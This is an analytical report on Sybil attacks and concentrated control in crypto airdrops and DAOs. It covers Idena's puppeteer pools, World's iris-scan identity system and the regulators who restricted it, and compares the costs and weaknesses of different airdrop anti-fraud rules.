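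Evidence on whether concentrated ownership hurts DAOs is mixed. *The Economics of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Laturnus, 2023) examined 2,377 DAOs and found that concentrated ownership mattered little for their value, while DAOs with higher voting participation performed better. *DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2023) used votes from more than 200 projects and found that those with more concentrated ownership grew more slowly. The link was weaker in large projects and in those whose tokens were hard to sell or rewarded long-term holding. These are correlations, and successful projects may attract both more holders and more voters.

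The argument about aligned stakes depends on voters owning their tokens long enough to bear the consequences of their votes. Beanstalk's attacker held the votes for only one transaction. A borrower of COMP owes as many tokens as they hold, so they lose nothing on those tokens if the price falls. Delegates may own few tokens. The argument is strongest for founders and investors with locked tokens, but they are also the most likely to do business with the project, as the dispute over Arbitrum's foundation showed.

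Being able to sell easily would have helped no one at Beanstalk, where the theft took seconds. At Compound, a holder could have sold during the delay after the vote, but at a price that already reflected the result. The bloc that causes the trouble can sell just as easily. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* compares large token holders to the major shareholders of a public company, except that token holders vote directly on fees and spending and can change their holdings quickly.

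Each departure can also strengthen the large holders who remain, because their share of the active electorate grows unless the buyer votes too.

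## Does proving that each claimant is a unique person stop capture?

Proof of personhood, meaning any method of checking that each account belongs to a different living human, can stop one operator from inventing thousands of claimants but not from hiring them. It seems to fix much of what went wrong with airdrops, since everyone would get one share, and one vote no matter how many tokens they bought. The Idena blockchain tried this from 2019 to 2022 and kept out nearly all fake people, but by the end 23 operators controlled at least 40% of its accounts.

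### What each method checks

Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, describe the ideal test as one that a person can easily pass once but not twice, and that a machine can't pass at all. They also want it to work without a central authority and without revealing who anyone is. None of the main methods meets all of these requirements.

Simultaneous puzzles make everyone take a test at the same moment, so one person can't take it for many accounts. Nobody has to reveal a name. The method fails if software can solve the puzzles, because a program can take thousands of tests at once.

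In vouching systems, existing members confirm new ones. Proof of Humanity asks each applicant for a video, a deposit and the support of at least one member. Other members then have several days to challenge the application, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. BrightID, a similar service, holds scheduled video calls where people confirm each other.

The members who vouch see a face, but they can't see who controls the account. A "puppeteer" can therefore control accounts that real people opened by passing the check themselves. According to *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, a puppeteer could get a Proof of Humanity account for about $30, with $20 going to network fees and $10 to the person in the video. A BrightID account might cost $50. The puppeteer would give recruits an app that looks like BrightID but secretly passes control of the account to someone else.

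Biometric checks measure the body, usually the iris or the face, and compare the measurements with those of everyone already enrolled. They probably give the strongest evidence of uniqueness, and they work for people who can't read instructions or don't know an existing member. But people can't replace an iris if their iris data leaks, and they have to trust whoever builds the scanner.

Checking official documents means relying on governments to establish that each claimant is a unique person. Some governments already pay people directly from their own records. The check is only as good as the issuer's records, and a government can refuse documents to people it dislikes. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that official identification is a problem for 1.1 billion people, many of whom are presumably among those a universal payout is most meant to reach.

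Repeating the check makes hiring people more expensive, but may not make it unprofitable. In *Secure, Scalable Proof-of-Stake Blockchains*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford models a system that pays a basic income to every verified identity and regularly pairs identities at random to verify each other. An attacker hires people to appear for fake identities, pays them from the income those identities collect, and uses the surplus to hire more people.

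If an identity stays valid when its holder attends only half of the sessions, one hired person can keep two identities valid. In Ford's model, an attacker then takes over a network of 10,000 honest users within 44 rounds. Requiring attendance at every session slows the attack, but when the attacker controls both identities in a pair, nobody has to appear. Larger groups make this much rarer. If a tenth of all identities are fake, a fake one has a one in ten chance of being paired with another fake, but only about a one in a billion chance of being in a group of ten made up entirely of fakes.

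Ford thinks full attendance and large groups might make the attack unattractive, since hiring people also takes effort that the model leaves out. But the model assumes that the checks never fail. Ford also points out that an online attacker can hire people in poorer countries, who will attend for less than the basic income is worth. Idena's puppeteers hired people this way.

### Idena's ceremony

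Idena launched in August 2019, promising each person one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) traces Idena's history up to a crisis in May 2022, using the public ledger, community forums and private messages.

Every one to three weeks, all participants worldwide logged on at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a series of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Other participants made the puzzles from random pairs of words, and an answer counted as correct if about two-thirds of the people judging it agreed. Newcomers needed an invitation and had to pass four of these ceremonies to reach full "human" status. Based on anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues think an unusually quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

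Participants earned Idena's token, IDNA. Half of the rewards were for taking part in the ceremonies, and the other half were for running a node, a computer that checks and records the network's transactions. The designers expected every account to run its own node, and each node had one vote.

Between January 2020 and May 2022, a verified account earned a median of $14 per round. As the token's price fell, this sometimes dropped to about $2 for perhaps half an hour of work, including setup.

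Idena also tried to stop people from selling verified accounts. Each account has a private key, a secret code that lets whoever holds it move the account's tokens. The network locked 20% of an account's rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake cancelled the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the stake as soon as the buyer had paid, so people had little reason to buy. The risk was greater with older accounts because they had larger stakes. Buyers would also have had to solve the puzzles themselves in every later round. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that these rules suppressed the trade in accounts.

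### How puppeteers got around the rules

Operators found that they could pay people to attend the ceremonies instead of buying their accounts. Observers first noticed groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. The tokens then moved to exchanges. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who received local currency for attending or recruiting others. Some operators distributed modified versions of Idena's software that hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles.

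The locked stake didn't stop these operators, because they held the keys from the start, and recruits who had never seen their key couldn't withdraw the stake. The requirement to pass the test again every few weeks was meant to burden anyone who bought an account, but an operator could simply pay recruits to take it as a regular shift.

Wages were low enough to make this profitable. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where they confirmed that puppeteers were working. Half an hour of work at those rates costs $1.09 in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia. An account earning $14 would leave the operator about $13, a fifth of it locked until the account closed. If the account earned $2, a Russian operator would still keep about 90 cents. These sums leave out the cost of running nodes, and nobody knows what the recruits received, if anything.

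Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2020 that Idena's rewards were about $50 to $60 a month, while the essay on economic security puts the cost of a puppet there at about $20 a month. A second identity cost far less than it earned, so farmers could profit from the payout even though every claimant was a real person.

Idena first tried to warn the recruits by adding watermarks to the puzzles, but the pools kept growing. The warnings had no effect on people who couldn't read them or didn't care, and operators could easily replace anyone who objected.

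In March 2021 the community decided to make the pools visible by allowing delegation. An account could join a pool that ran a single node for all its members, without giving the operator its private key. The operator received the members' rewards and decided how to share them, and could also close a member's account and take its locked stake. In return, the pool had only one vote. A member who left had to wait three rounds to get their own vote back.

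Delegation made pools visible, but it also made them cheaper. Let a be the number of accounts in a pool, c the ceremony reward per account, m the reward for running a node, t the cost of a person's time and n the cost of a node. The pool's profit went from

a(c + m − t − n)

to

a(c + m − t) − n

The saving each round is (a − 1)n, where a is the number of accounts and n is the cost of a node. If a node cost $2 a round, a pool of 500 accounts would have saved $998, and someone with a single account would have saved nothing.

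### Who collected the rewards

Solo accounts fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. The number of solo accounts stayed between about 4,100 and 5,400, so nearly all the growth came from pools. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

The table shows the position on 7 May 2022. The figures for small pools are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.

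| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Large pools earned more per account because they kept their nodes running all the time.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Transfers between some pools suggested shared owners, so they grouped the 31 pools into 23 entities. Those 23 made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct participants but controlled at least 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them, one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin, controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

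Each pool had only one vote, so solo participants kept a large majority, which they used in 2022 to change Idena's staking rules. If each account had been given a vote, the 23 pool operators would have held roughly 40% of the votes.

This protection depended on the pools declaring themselves, which they did because sharing a node saved money. An operator could have released a pool's accounts, given each its own node and regained all their votes after three rounds. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this, probably because operators valued the savings more than the votes. Operators might be more tempted in a larger network with more to vote on, such as a public fund.

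### Were the recruits customers or puppets?

The ledger doesn't show who knows a private key, so Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred it from patterns in account activity. In all 31 pools, groups of accounts joined or left at the same moment or one after another, which suggests one person was operating them. When accounts closed, their locked stakes went to the operator. In nearly all the pools, operators also kept the members' other rewards, and accounts handed over even what they had earned before joining, to which a service provider would have no obvious claim.

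Two pools showed less consistent patterns. One belonged to an Egyptian operator who had sent some money back to members but had also shared a video of children taking part. The study did not establish whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

Pool operators said they were providing a service. Anyone earning rewards alone had to keep a computer running, maintain a stable connection, update the software and find a way to turn IDNA into cash. A participant might willingly give an operator their key to avoid this work, much as people leave tokens with Binance. Operators also said that some members who had learned how the system worked had come back. Because operators paid members outside the ledger, the ledger would not show whether an operator took a small fee or kept nearly everything.

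Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that such a service would have left other traces, but they found no advertising for it, no lawsuits and no member complaints in the community's forums. This is weak evidence, because a recruit who received the agreed wage had no reason to complain, and one who hadn't might never have heard of the forums. It is stronger evidence that the Russian and Indonesian operators, who together controlled about 14% of accounts, openly said they paid people to attend.

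The 40% figure is therefore strong evidence of who controlled the accounts, but weaker evidence that the recruits were deceived or badly paid. It may also understate that control. Ohlhaver and colleagues did not examine 84 other pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held 21.5% of the network. Like the known puppeteers' pools, these kept small wallet balances, which suggests that their operators cashed out regularly.

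Two of the study's three authors, Idena founder Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman, hold Idena tokens. Berman also worked on the 2020 review. The third author, Puja Ohlhaver, holds none and received no payment for the work. A founder has little to gain from reporting that the original design failed, though the failure helps justify the design that replaced it. The account data are public, so other researchers could check the shares.

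### Can AI pass these tests now?

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that Idena's puzzles kept bots out between August 2019 and May 2022. That is weak evidence that the puzzles would stop the models of late 2026, which are far better at interpreting pictures. The researchers themselves warn that newer models may pass. In August 2022, Idena began adding noise to the pictures to make them harder for software to recognise. It would be unwise to base a payout on such puzzles without testing them against current models and repeating the tests as new ones come out.

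A program wouldn't have to be as good as a person. If it picked the right order four times out of five, it would get all six puzzles right in about a quarter of its attempts (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and a puppeteer could enter thousands of accounts and keep the ones that passed. Idena's invitation requirement for newcomers would slow this down, but the limit of two or three accounts per person would no longer apply, and the puppeteer would save the dollar or less that each human recruit costs.

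Video is already unreliable evidence. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reproduces a post from World, which sells a defence against deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The post is about an employee of the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. If colleagues can be faked that well, so can strangers on a vouching call. An iris scanner that people must visit in person is harder to fool, though World's own technical paper expects that determined attackers may manage it.

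### World pays people to scan their eyes

World, which launched as Worldcoin, is the largest proof-of-personhood system. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, develops it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises and issues a credential called a World ID if the person hasn't enrolled before. People who pass can receive grants of a token called WLD. Weiss (2025) reported that Americans could claim it from April 2025.

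Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites a company figure of about 17.9 million World sign-ups in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. This probably counts only people who had scanned their eyes. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported a year earlier that World had issued 26.1 million IDs, but only 12.35 million holders had visited an Orb. The company's original target was a billion people by 2023.

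World's founders have suggested it could one day distribute a basic income funded by AI. Its technical paper says the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a share of an AI company's profits. Until then, World pays out WLD, which Torpey reports was down about 95% in October 2026 from its peak. Insiders received a quarter of the tokens, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues.

People have sold their World accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 news report that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The price was allegedly $30 at one point, according to another article. This shows that a market existed in 2023, but not how large it was or whether it still operates.

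World has since made a bought account harder to use. Its Face Auth feature, first piloted in September 2024, compares a live selfie with the picture the Orb took, so a buyer needs the original person at each check. World concedes in its technical paper that it can't be certain that a user's phone is running the right software or showing a real camera image. Even if the check works perfectly, a puppeteer can still use the Idena method and pay the same person to take the selfie every time. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect this kind of rental wherever a system makes accounts difficult to sell, as happened at Idena, but they don't report any confirmed case at World.

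A rented World ID is also becoming more valuable to whoever controls it, because in 2026 World announced or expanded the ID's use for Zoom calls, Tinder profiles and concert tickets.

World's AgentKit lets people delegate their credentials to AI agents that shop or book meetings for them, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. A valid credential therefore no longer shows that its owner is present. If one operator ran the agents of many recruits, the arrangement would closely resemble an Idena pool.

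### Regulators' objections to payment

World has paid recruiters as well as the people it scans. According to the encyclopedia entry *World (blockchain)*, independent contractors earned a fee for each new user they signed up. Such a fee gives recruiters a reason to enrol people who don't understand what they are joining, as Idena's operators did.

Brazil's data protection authority has examined these incentives in most detail. In January 2025 it ordered World to stop paying for iris scans, though it allowed the scans themselves. One of its directors, Miola (2025), explained in a vote, *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, that Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed. The authority thought payment interfered with free choice, and that many people seemed not to know they were creating a global digital identity.

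World tried to keep paying users while separating the payments from the eye scan. In March 2025 it proposed that users install a separate small app to claim their tokens, which it would release gradually. The authority refused because people would still receive the money, and it set a daily fine for breaking the order. In May World instead offered to pay people who had scanned their eyes in WLD for each friend they invited who also got scanned, with invitations allowed after 24 hours.

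The authority's technical staff accepted the referral plan, but Arthur Sabbat, another director, argued in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025) that the money would still depend on collecting biometric data from new people. He also noted that scanning sites were concentrated in outlying districts and places with many low-income passers-by. The authority decided to keep the ban in August 2025, according to the OECD's *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns* (2025).

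Other authorities have gone further:

- In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive", as Torpey reports.
- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there, finding that it had used WLD grants to induce consent.
- In September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity*, the Philippine regulator told the company to stop. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, quotes its view that consent given under the lure of compensation "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice".
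- In November 2025, DL News reports, Thailand ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend its operations.
- In June 2026, Colombia made its closure of World's operations final, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*. OlarteMoure's *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent* says that the case concerned payments for scans without informed consent.

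These rulings pose a problem for any payout that requires a biometric check, because the people who most need the money are the least free to refuse the scan. They are also the cheapest for a puppeteer to hire. Banning the payment, as Brazil did, removes the pressure on them but also removes the payout. Shutting down the system in a country leaves everyone there unable to claim, so the payout is no longer universal.

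The objection may not apply to every design. Brazil's order was precautionary, and the authority hadn't yet made a final decision on whether World's consent was valid. World also tried to replace consent with fraud prevention as its legal basis, but Miola rejected this partly because the company made the change during an investigation. A legislature could set a different legal basis for a payout from the start. Even then, people would have to hand over biometric data to get the money.

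### Unique people who are not independent

Idena's test established that a different human was behind nearly every account, but not that this person held the key, received the money or was free to ignore instructions. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that hiring people to act on an operator's orders is, in effect, a Sybil attack. The operator captures the payout much as they would with fake claimants, except that some of the money goes to the recruits as wages.

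Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A proof of complete knowledge shows that someone can use a private key in any way they like, so they can't have sold a binding promise to vote a certain way. But it doesn't show that the person with the key is the one who passed the test. Many of Idena's puppeteers could have produced this proof because they had full use of their recruits' keys.

A more promising idea from the essay on economic security is to help recruits take their accounts back. Proof of Humanity could let a person accept a puppeteer's payment, then return, prove who they are and claim both the account and the deposit. If a fraction r of recruits did this, the average cost of each account the puppeteer kept would rise by

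(1/(1 − r) − 1) × deposit

With a deposit of $150, the extra cost is $150 if half of the recruits reclaim and $600 if four-fifths do. This defence also gets stronger as the payout grows, because recruits have more to gain by returning.

Idena's experience suggests that r may be small. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe a pool operator who complained of theft after a participant apparently obtained the account's key and took the stake and the pool's rewards, but they say such cases were rare. To reclaim, a recruit must know that it is possible, have internet access and not fear the operator. The essay suggests live interviews in which a member explains the right to reclaim and asks whether anyone is paying or pressuring the applicant. An operator could still coach applicants to lie.

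Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that any single worldwide identity system can fix the problem. They prefer many overlapping systems based on people's real social groups, and voting rules that give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. This might limit a puppeteer's votes, but it's less clear how it would protect an equal cash payment.

They also warn against banning all coordination, since telling good arrangements from bad ones would require watching everyone's private dealings. If five relatives let one of them hold their keys and run a shared node, their accounts can show the same pattern of transfers as the accounts of five strangers working for a puppeteer.

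## Which airdrop rules reduced capture, and at what cost?

Filtering out suspected fake (Sybil) accounts has the best evidence of any airdrop rule. By LayerZero's own count, its filter stopped these accounts from receiving about 12% of its 2024 airdrop, though it probably excluded some real users. Issuers have also tried or proposed paying in several rounds, delaying payment, banning transfers, paying in discounts, reducing the return on larger stakes and giving investors nothing. The evidence for these rules is a mathematical model or the experience of a few projects, and the rules' effects are hard to isolate because projects also differ in their products, timing and token prices.

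### Filtering, confessions and bounties

LayerZero announced an airdrop of its token, ZRO, in December 2023 but didn't take its snapshot until 1 May 2024, which gave farmers five months to build transaction histories. Luo and colleagues studied 198 groups that other users later reported. After the announcement, these groups passed money along chains of addresses far more often and in much smaller amounts.

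Two days after the snapshot, LayerZero offered Sybil claimants an amnesty (Mitch, 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). They had two weeks to report their own addresses and keep 15% of their allocation. After that, anyone it identified as a Sybil would get nothing, and outsiders could report remaining Sybils for a bounty of 10% of the allocation.

According to crypto.news, LayerZero first flagged over 2 million addresses, then applied stricter criteria and cut the list to 803,093. That was 13% of the six million addresses that had used the service, according to Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*. The list was preliminary. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) reports that 1.28 million wallets eventually qualified.

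The number of tokens withheld is a better measure of what the filter achieved. The LayerZero Foundation says its checks, the confessions and the bounties together kept about 10 million ZRO from Sybil addresses. Those tokens were worth about $40 million at the launch price of $4 and made up 12% of the 85 million in the airdrop. The smallest grant in the main part of the airdrop was 25 tokens, so 10 million tokens would have covered at most 400,000 grants. At least about half of the flagged addresses would have received fewer than 25 tokens, or nothing, even without the filter. The 10 million figure also leaves out fake claims that got through.

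Few farmers confessed. ForkLog (2024) reported about 100,000 confessed addresses four days before the deadline, and ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024) put the final number at more than 100,000, or about one in eight of the published list. In Luo and colleagues' model, publicising confessions should prompt more of them, but the rounded figures show no late surge. Their formula for the best offer is also doubtful, because it implies that an issuer who cares more about stopping fakes should offer less for a confession.

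An amnesty is safe only if farmers don't expect it. Suppose a fake identity costs $20 and each claim pays $1,000. A farmer who could count on keeping 15% of each claim by confessing would collect $150 per identity, a profit of $130 however good the filter was. LayerZero made its offer after the snapshot, so it couldn't attract new farmers to that airdrop, but it may have encouraged them to farm others.

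The bounty drew more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours, and some users complained that accusers were knowingly submitting false claims. LayerZero paused the programme for a day or two. Its rules required each report to cover at least 20 addresses and use a method unlikely to catch real users, but people who filed false reports risked almost nothing.

Bryan Pellegrino, LayerZero's chief executive, proposed that accusers post a bond of 0.02 ether, about $60. For a report on 20 addresses due 25 tokens each, the bounty would be 50 ZRO, or $200 at the launch price. If a failed report forfeited the bond, an accuser with a chance p of success would still profit whenever

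200p > 60(1 − p)

which holds for any p above 23%. Longer reports would pay at even worse odds, so a flat bond would not have stopped speculative accusations.

It is hard to tell how many real users the filter excluded. Unchained (2024) quotes critics who found LayerZero's definition of a Sybil too vague. The definition covered users of Merkly, an app built on LayerZero, although one critic said LayerZero had promoted the app. Another argued that farmers had helped test the network and boosted its early usage figures. Pellegrino replied that "a real user doing real things" should be fine. In June, DL News' *More airdrops are coming, promising billions in tokens* reported that LayerZero had not publicly answered users who said it had left them out. The complaints and the 30,000 appeals don't show how many exclusions were errors, because two of the critics in May were known for their farming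 strategies and farmers can appeal as easily as anyone.

A user wrongly labeled a Sybil in one airdrop can also be excluded from others. Liu and Zhu note that some later airdrops copied Hop's list of Sybil addresses and disqualified everyone on it. They call this inappropriate because the evidence against an account is weak without matching activity and regular transfers between addresses.

LayerZero's daily messages fell by about 90%, from 348,000 just before the snapshot to 31,000 on 17 June. The Block attributes the fall to Sybils leaving, while Pellegrino told Unchained that the snapshot, not the filter, had caused it. Both explanations could be right, since farmers had little reason to continue after the snapshot. Messages recovered to 300,000 in the week claims opened, perhaps because people were moving the new token.

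LayerZero also made recipients donate 10 cents per ZRO to a fund for Ethereum's developers before they could claim (The Block, *LayerZero asks eligible users to pay 10 cents per ZRO*, 2024). The donation was 2.5% of the launch price, and it did little to deter farmers because someone with a thousand addresses paid the same rate as someone with one.

Filters can also catch suspicious addresses that an identity check misses. Polk says Linea's users had already passed a proof-of-humanity check before Nansen examined their addresses, yet Nansen flagged almost 40% of them.

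### Several rounds with changing criteria

An issuer that pays in several rounds can check after each one which addresses send their tokens to the same place, then exclude those addresses from the next. At Celestia, such transfers revealed many farms, but only after the airdrop was over.

Suppose each address is due $1,000 in four rounds of $250, and the issuer detects and excludes half of the remaining fakes after each round. A fake address then collects $469 on average. If the issuer also wrongly excludes 5% of the remaining real users each time, a real user collects $927 on average. Changing the criteria between rounds makes it harder for farmers to know which actions to automate, though honest users face the same uncertainty.

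Further rounds also make a fake address more valuable, because it may collect again. A farmer who knows the issuer will study the first payment can send each address's tokens to a different exchange account or leave them untouched until the last round.

Optimism is the best-known project to have paid in several rounds, but the sales data from Messias and colleagues cover only its first round, so they can't show whether later rounds did better. LayerZero planned further distributions every 12 months for three years, which would give farmers a reason to maintain their addresses.

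### Lock-ups, vesting and rewards for holding

With vesting, claimants receive their tokens only after a waiting period, and often only if they still qualify. This prevents immediate resale and may deter farmers who would rather move on to the next airdrop.

Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, model when vesting makes fake claims unprofitable. Let v be the reward, c the cost of a fake claim, T the number of months before payment and q the chance that a fake claim still qualifies from one month to the next. The issuer audits some claims each month, and if it catches one of a farmer's addresses, the farmer loses the rewards on all of them and pays a penalty P. Farming doesn't pay if

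qᵀ·v ≤ c + T·L·P

L, the monthly risk of detection, equals −ln(1 − as), where a is the share of claims audited each month and s is the chance that an audit exposes a fake.

Without audits, L is zero and only vesting can deter farmers, but it can drive out real users first. Suppose the reward is $1,000, a fake claim costs $20, and 90% of fake claims and 97% of real ones survive each month. The waiting period then has to last 38 months to make fake claims unprofitable, by which time only 31% of real users still qualify. If 95% of fake claims survive each month, it has to last 77 months. A real user's expected reward is then $96, so qualifying isn't worthwhile for anyone who has to spend $100 of time and fees to do it.

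Audits shorten the wait. If 90% of fakes survive each month, a 12-month wait is enough when the issuer checks a tenth of claims each month, catches half of the fakes it checks and can seize a $500 deposit. At 12 months, 69% of real users still qualify. But if P, the amount the issuer can seize, is zero, the detection term drops out of the condition. LayerZero's farmers had posted no deposit, so those it caught lost only their reward and whatever they had spent.

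The model assumes that real users are more persistent than farmers, which may be wrong because a script can check in every month without fail. Idena's large pools earned more per account than individuals did because the pools kept their nodes running, and half of the wallets in Uniswap's airdrop had gone 610 days without a transaction by late 2022. If fake accounts outlast real users, vesting increases the farmers' share.

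LayerZero tried a small reward for staying. According to CryptoRank, it divided unclaimed ZRO among people who had claimed their grant and made at least one transaction since the launch, with shares proportional to their original claims. This was a weak test of commitment because one transaction costs a farmer very little.

Holders can also get around a lock-up by selling a substitute for the locked token, as Convex's customers did at Curve. In the DL News report, vesting is only a researcher's suggestion for reducing mass selling. The low sale rates at dYdX and Arkham are not good evidence that a rule made people keep their tokens, because the count missed indirect sales.

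### Tokens that nobody can transfer

Banning transfers stops farmers from reselling tokens, their usual way of getting cash. In Javarone and colleagues' model, resale value adds to the reward. If a membership badge brings its holder $100 of benefits and then sells for $300, a second identity is worth up to $400 instead of $100. The issuer then needs longer vesting or more audits to deter farmers.

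A ban on transfers also hurts honest recipients who need money. Someone with 400 untransferable UNI could vote on Uniswap's fees but couldn't sell the tokens to pay rent. That might be acceptable if a payout is meant to distribute votes, but it would defeat the purpose of one meant to spread purchasing power.

People can still sell the account that holds the token. Idena's locked stake discouraged this because a seller could cancel the account's verified status after the sale. The buyer then had to pass at least three more ceremonies in a row to restore that status, and replacing the stake wasn't enough.

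Ohlhaver and colleagues observed that operators preferred to hire people privately rather than use technical schemes for selling limited control of a key, and that hiring may have been easier. The network could punish a sale on its ledger but couldn't detect cash payments in Indonesia. Binance's BAB token, which is bound to one account, didn't keep farmers away either, since Liu and colleagues took their confirmed Sybil addresses from an airdrop tied to it.

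### Fee discounts and services

Messias and colleagues suggest rewards that people can use only within the project, like frequent-flyer points, such as discounts on future transaction fees or service credits for those who keep their tokens. They give no data from an airdrop that tried either one.

A $100 fee credit saves $100 for someone who would have paid that much in fees, perhaps $20 for an occasional user, and nothing for a farmer who planned to leave after the airdrop. But a farmer with a thousand credited addresses could send other people's transactions through those addresses and charge slightly less than the normal fee, which would turn even untransferable credits into cash.

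Credits also favour people who already use the service heavily. That may be the aim for a project trying to keep its customers, but it is a serious drawback for a universal payout, because a $100 credit is worth much more to some people than to others, and nothing to those who never use the network.

### Rewards that rise more slowly than the stake

Idena adopted "sublinear identity staking" in May 2022, when the spread of puppeteers had put its system of equal rewards in crisis. Each account must still belong to a verified person, but its reward now rises less than proportionally with the tokens locked in it. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this an intermediate between proof of personhood and proof of stake, where rewards and votes depend on money.

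If an account with a stake of s earns sᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, splitting a stake equally over n accounts multiplies its earnings by n¹⁻ᵅ, while holding n times the stake in one account multiplies earnings by nᵅ. The product of these two factors is always n, so reducing the gain from splitting increases the advantage of wealth. The table shows this tradeoff for n = 100.

| Exponent α | Gain from splitting a stake over 100 accounts | Advantage of someone with 100 times the stake |
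|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal rewards) | 100 times | None |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 1.6 times | 63 times |
| 1 (proportional rewards) | None | 100 times |

When Idena rewarded everyone equally, a puppeteer needed only recruits. Under its staking rule, the puppeteer also has to lock up money in every account, and a recruit who gets hold of the key could take that money. This should make small, poorly funded puppet farms less attractive. But participants with no savings no longer earn as much as others, so Idena gave up the equal payout it had set out to provide.

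It is unknown whether the change reduced puppeteering. Ohlhaver and colleagues' data end in May 2022, and they left the results for a later essay. Idena's profile on Karma, a site that tracks crypto projects, describes its identities as "puppet-resistant" and attributes this to regular validation and sublinear staking, but gives no figures.

### No tokens for investors

Some projects concentrate ownership before farmers claim any tokens. LayerZero reserved 32.2% of ZRO for investors and advisers and 25.5% for current and future staff, a total of 577 million tokens. These insiders were due nearly 58 tokens for every one that LayerZero's filter kept from Sybil claimants. The lock-up made them wait a year for their first tokens and three years for the last, which delayed their sales but didn't reduce their share.

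In 2024, Hyperliquid reserved none of its HYPE tokens for outside investors, although its own team received a large allocation. This removed one group of large voters and the threat of investors selling when their lock-ups ended. But it didn't keep ownership with the exchange's users. By Hecquet's count, 86% of the wallets that received the airdrop had sold all their tokens by July 2026. His data don't identify the buyers, so we can't tell from them whether HYPE's ownership became more concentrated than that of a token with outside investors.

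In the older cases of Yearn and SushiSwap, votes became about as concentrated as in projects with large insider allocations. Hyperliquid's success may have little to do with excluding investors, since its revenue paid for large buybacks. A project without paying customers could exclude investors and still end up with a worthless token.

LayerZero instead limited what voters can capture. Every six months, ZRO holders vote only on whether the network should charge a fee. The fee would be used to buy and destroy tokens, or be destroyed directly. A hostile majority therefore can't vote itself the treasury, as Humpy's bloc tried to do at Compound. But ordinary holders also have no vote on the 14.5% of the supply meant for grants and growth, which the foundation manages.

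### The rules compared

Issuers have used every rule in the table except fee discounts, which are only a proposal here. Filtering is the only rule with an estimate of the tokens it saved.

| Rule | Route it closes | New weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with confessions and bounties | Sybil claims that the issuer can detect | Wrong exclusions, false accusations and farmers who expect an amnesty | Medium; LayerZero's own estimate of tokens saved, with no error rate |
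| Several rounds with changing criteria | Sybil claims in later rounds | Farmers have a reason to maintain addresses | Low; no comparison of Optimism's rounds |
| Lock-ups and vesting | Resale until the tokens unlock, and perhaps some Sybil claims | Real users drop out, and holders sell substitutes | Low; a model without airdrop data |
| Tokens that nobody can transfer | Open resale | Paid control of accounts, and no cash for honest recipients | Medium; Idena suppressed account sales, but operators hired people instead |
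| Fee discounts or services | Most resale | Little value to light users, and resale of discounted access | None; proposal only |
| Rewards that rise more slowly than the stake | Cheap farms of accounts with little money in them | Larger rewards for richer people | Low; no published results from Idena's change |
| No investor allocation | Control by investors from the start | Teams and later buyers can still gather votes | Low; a few projects, two of which became concentrated anyway |

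## What happens when a government knows who is eligible?

A government with good records can pay almost everyone the right amount, but official identity numbers do not stop fraud by themselves. During the pandemic, the US tax agency sent stimulus cheques to people already in its files, and auditors found that it calculated the correct amount for 99.48% of those who got the third payment. US states paid unemployment benefits to people who applied, and fraudsters probably took more than a tenth of the money. Both programmes identified people mainly by Social Security number.

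Stricter checks can stop some of this fraud, but they also turn away eligible people. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, reforms that relied on fingerprint checks left at least 1.5 million people without their food rations at some point.

### Benefits claimed in other people's names

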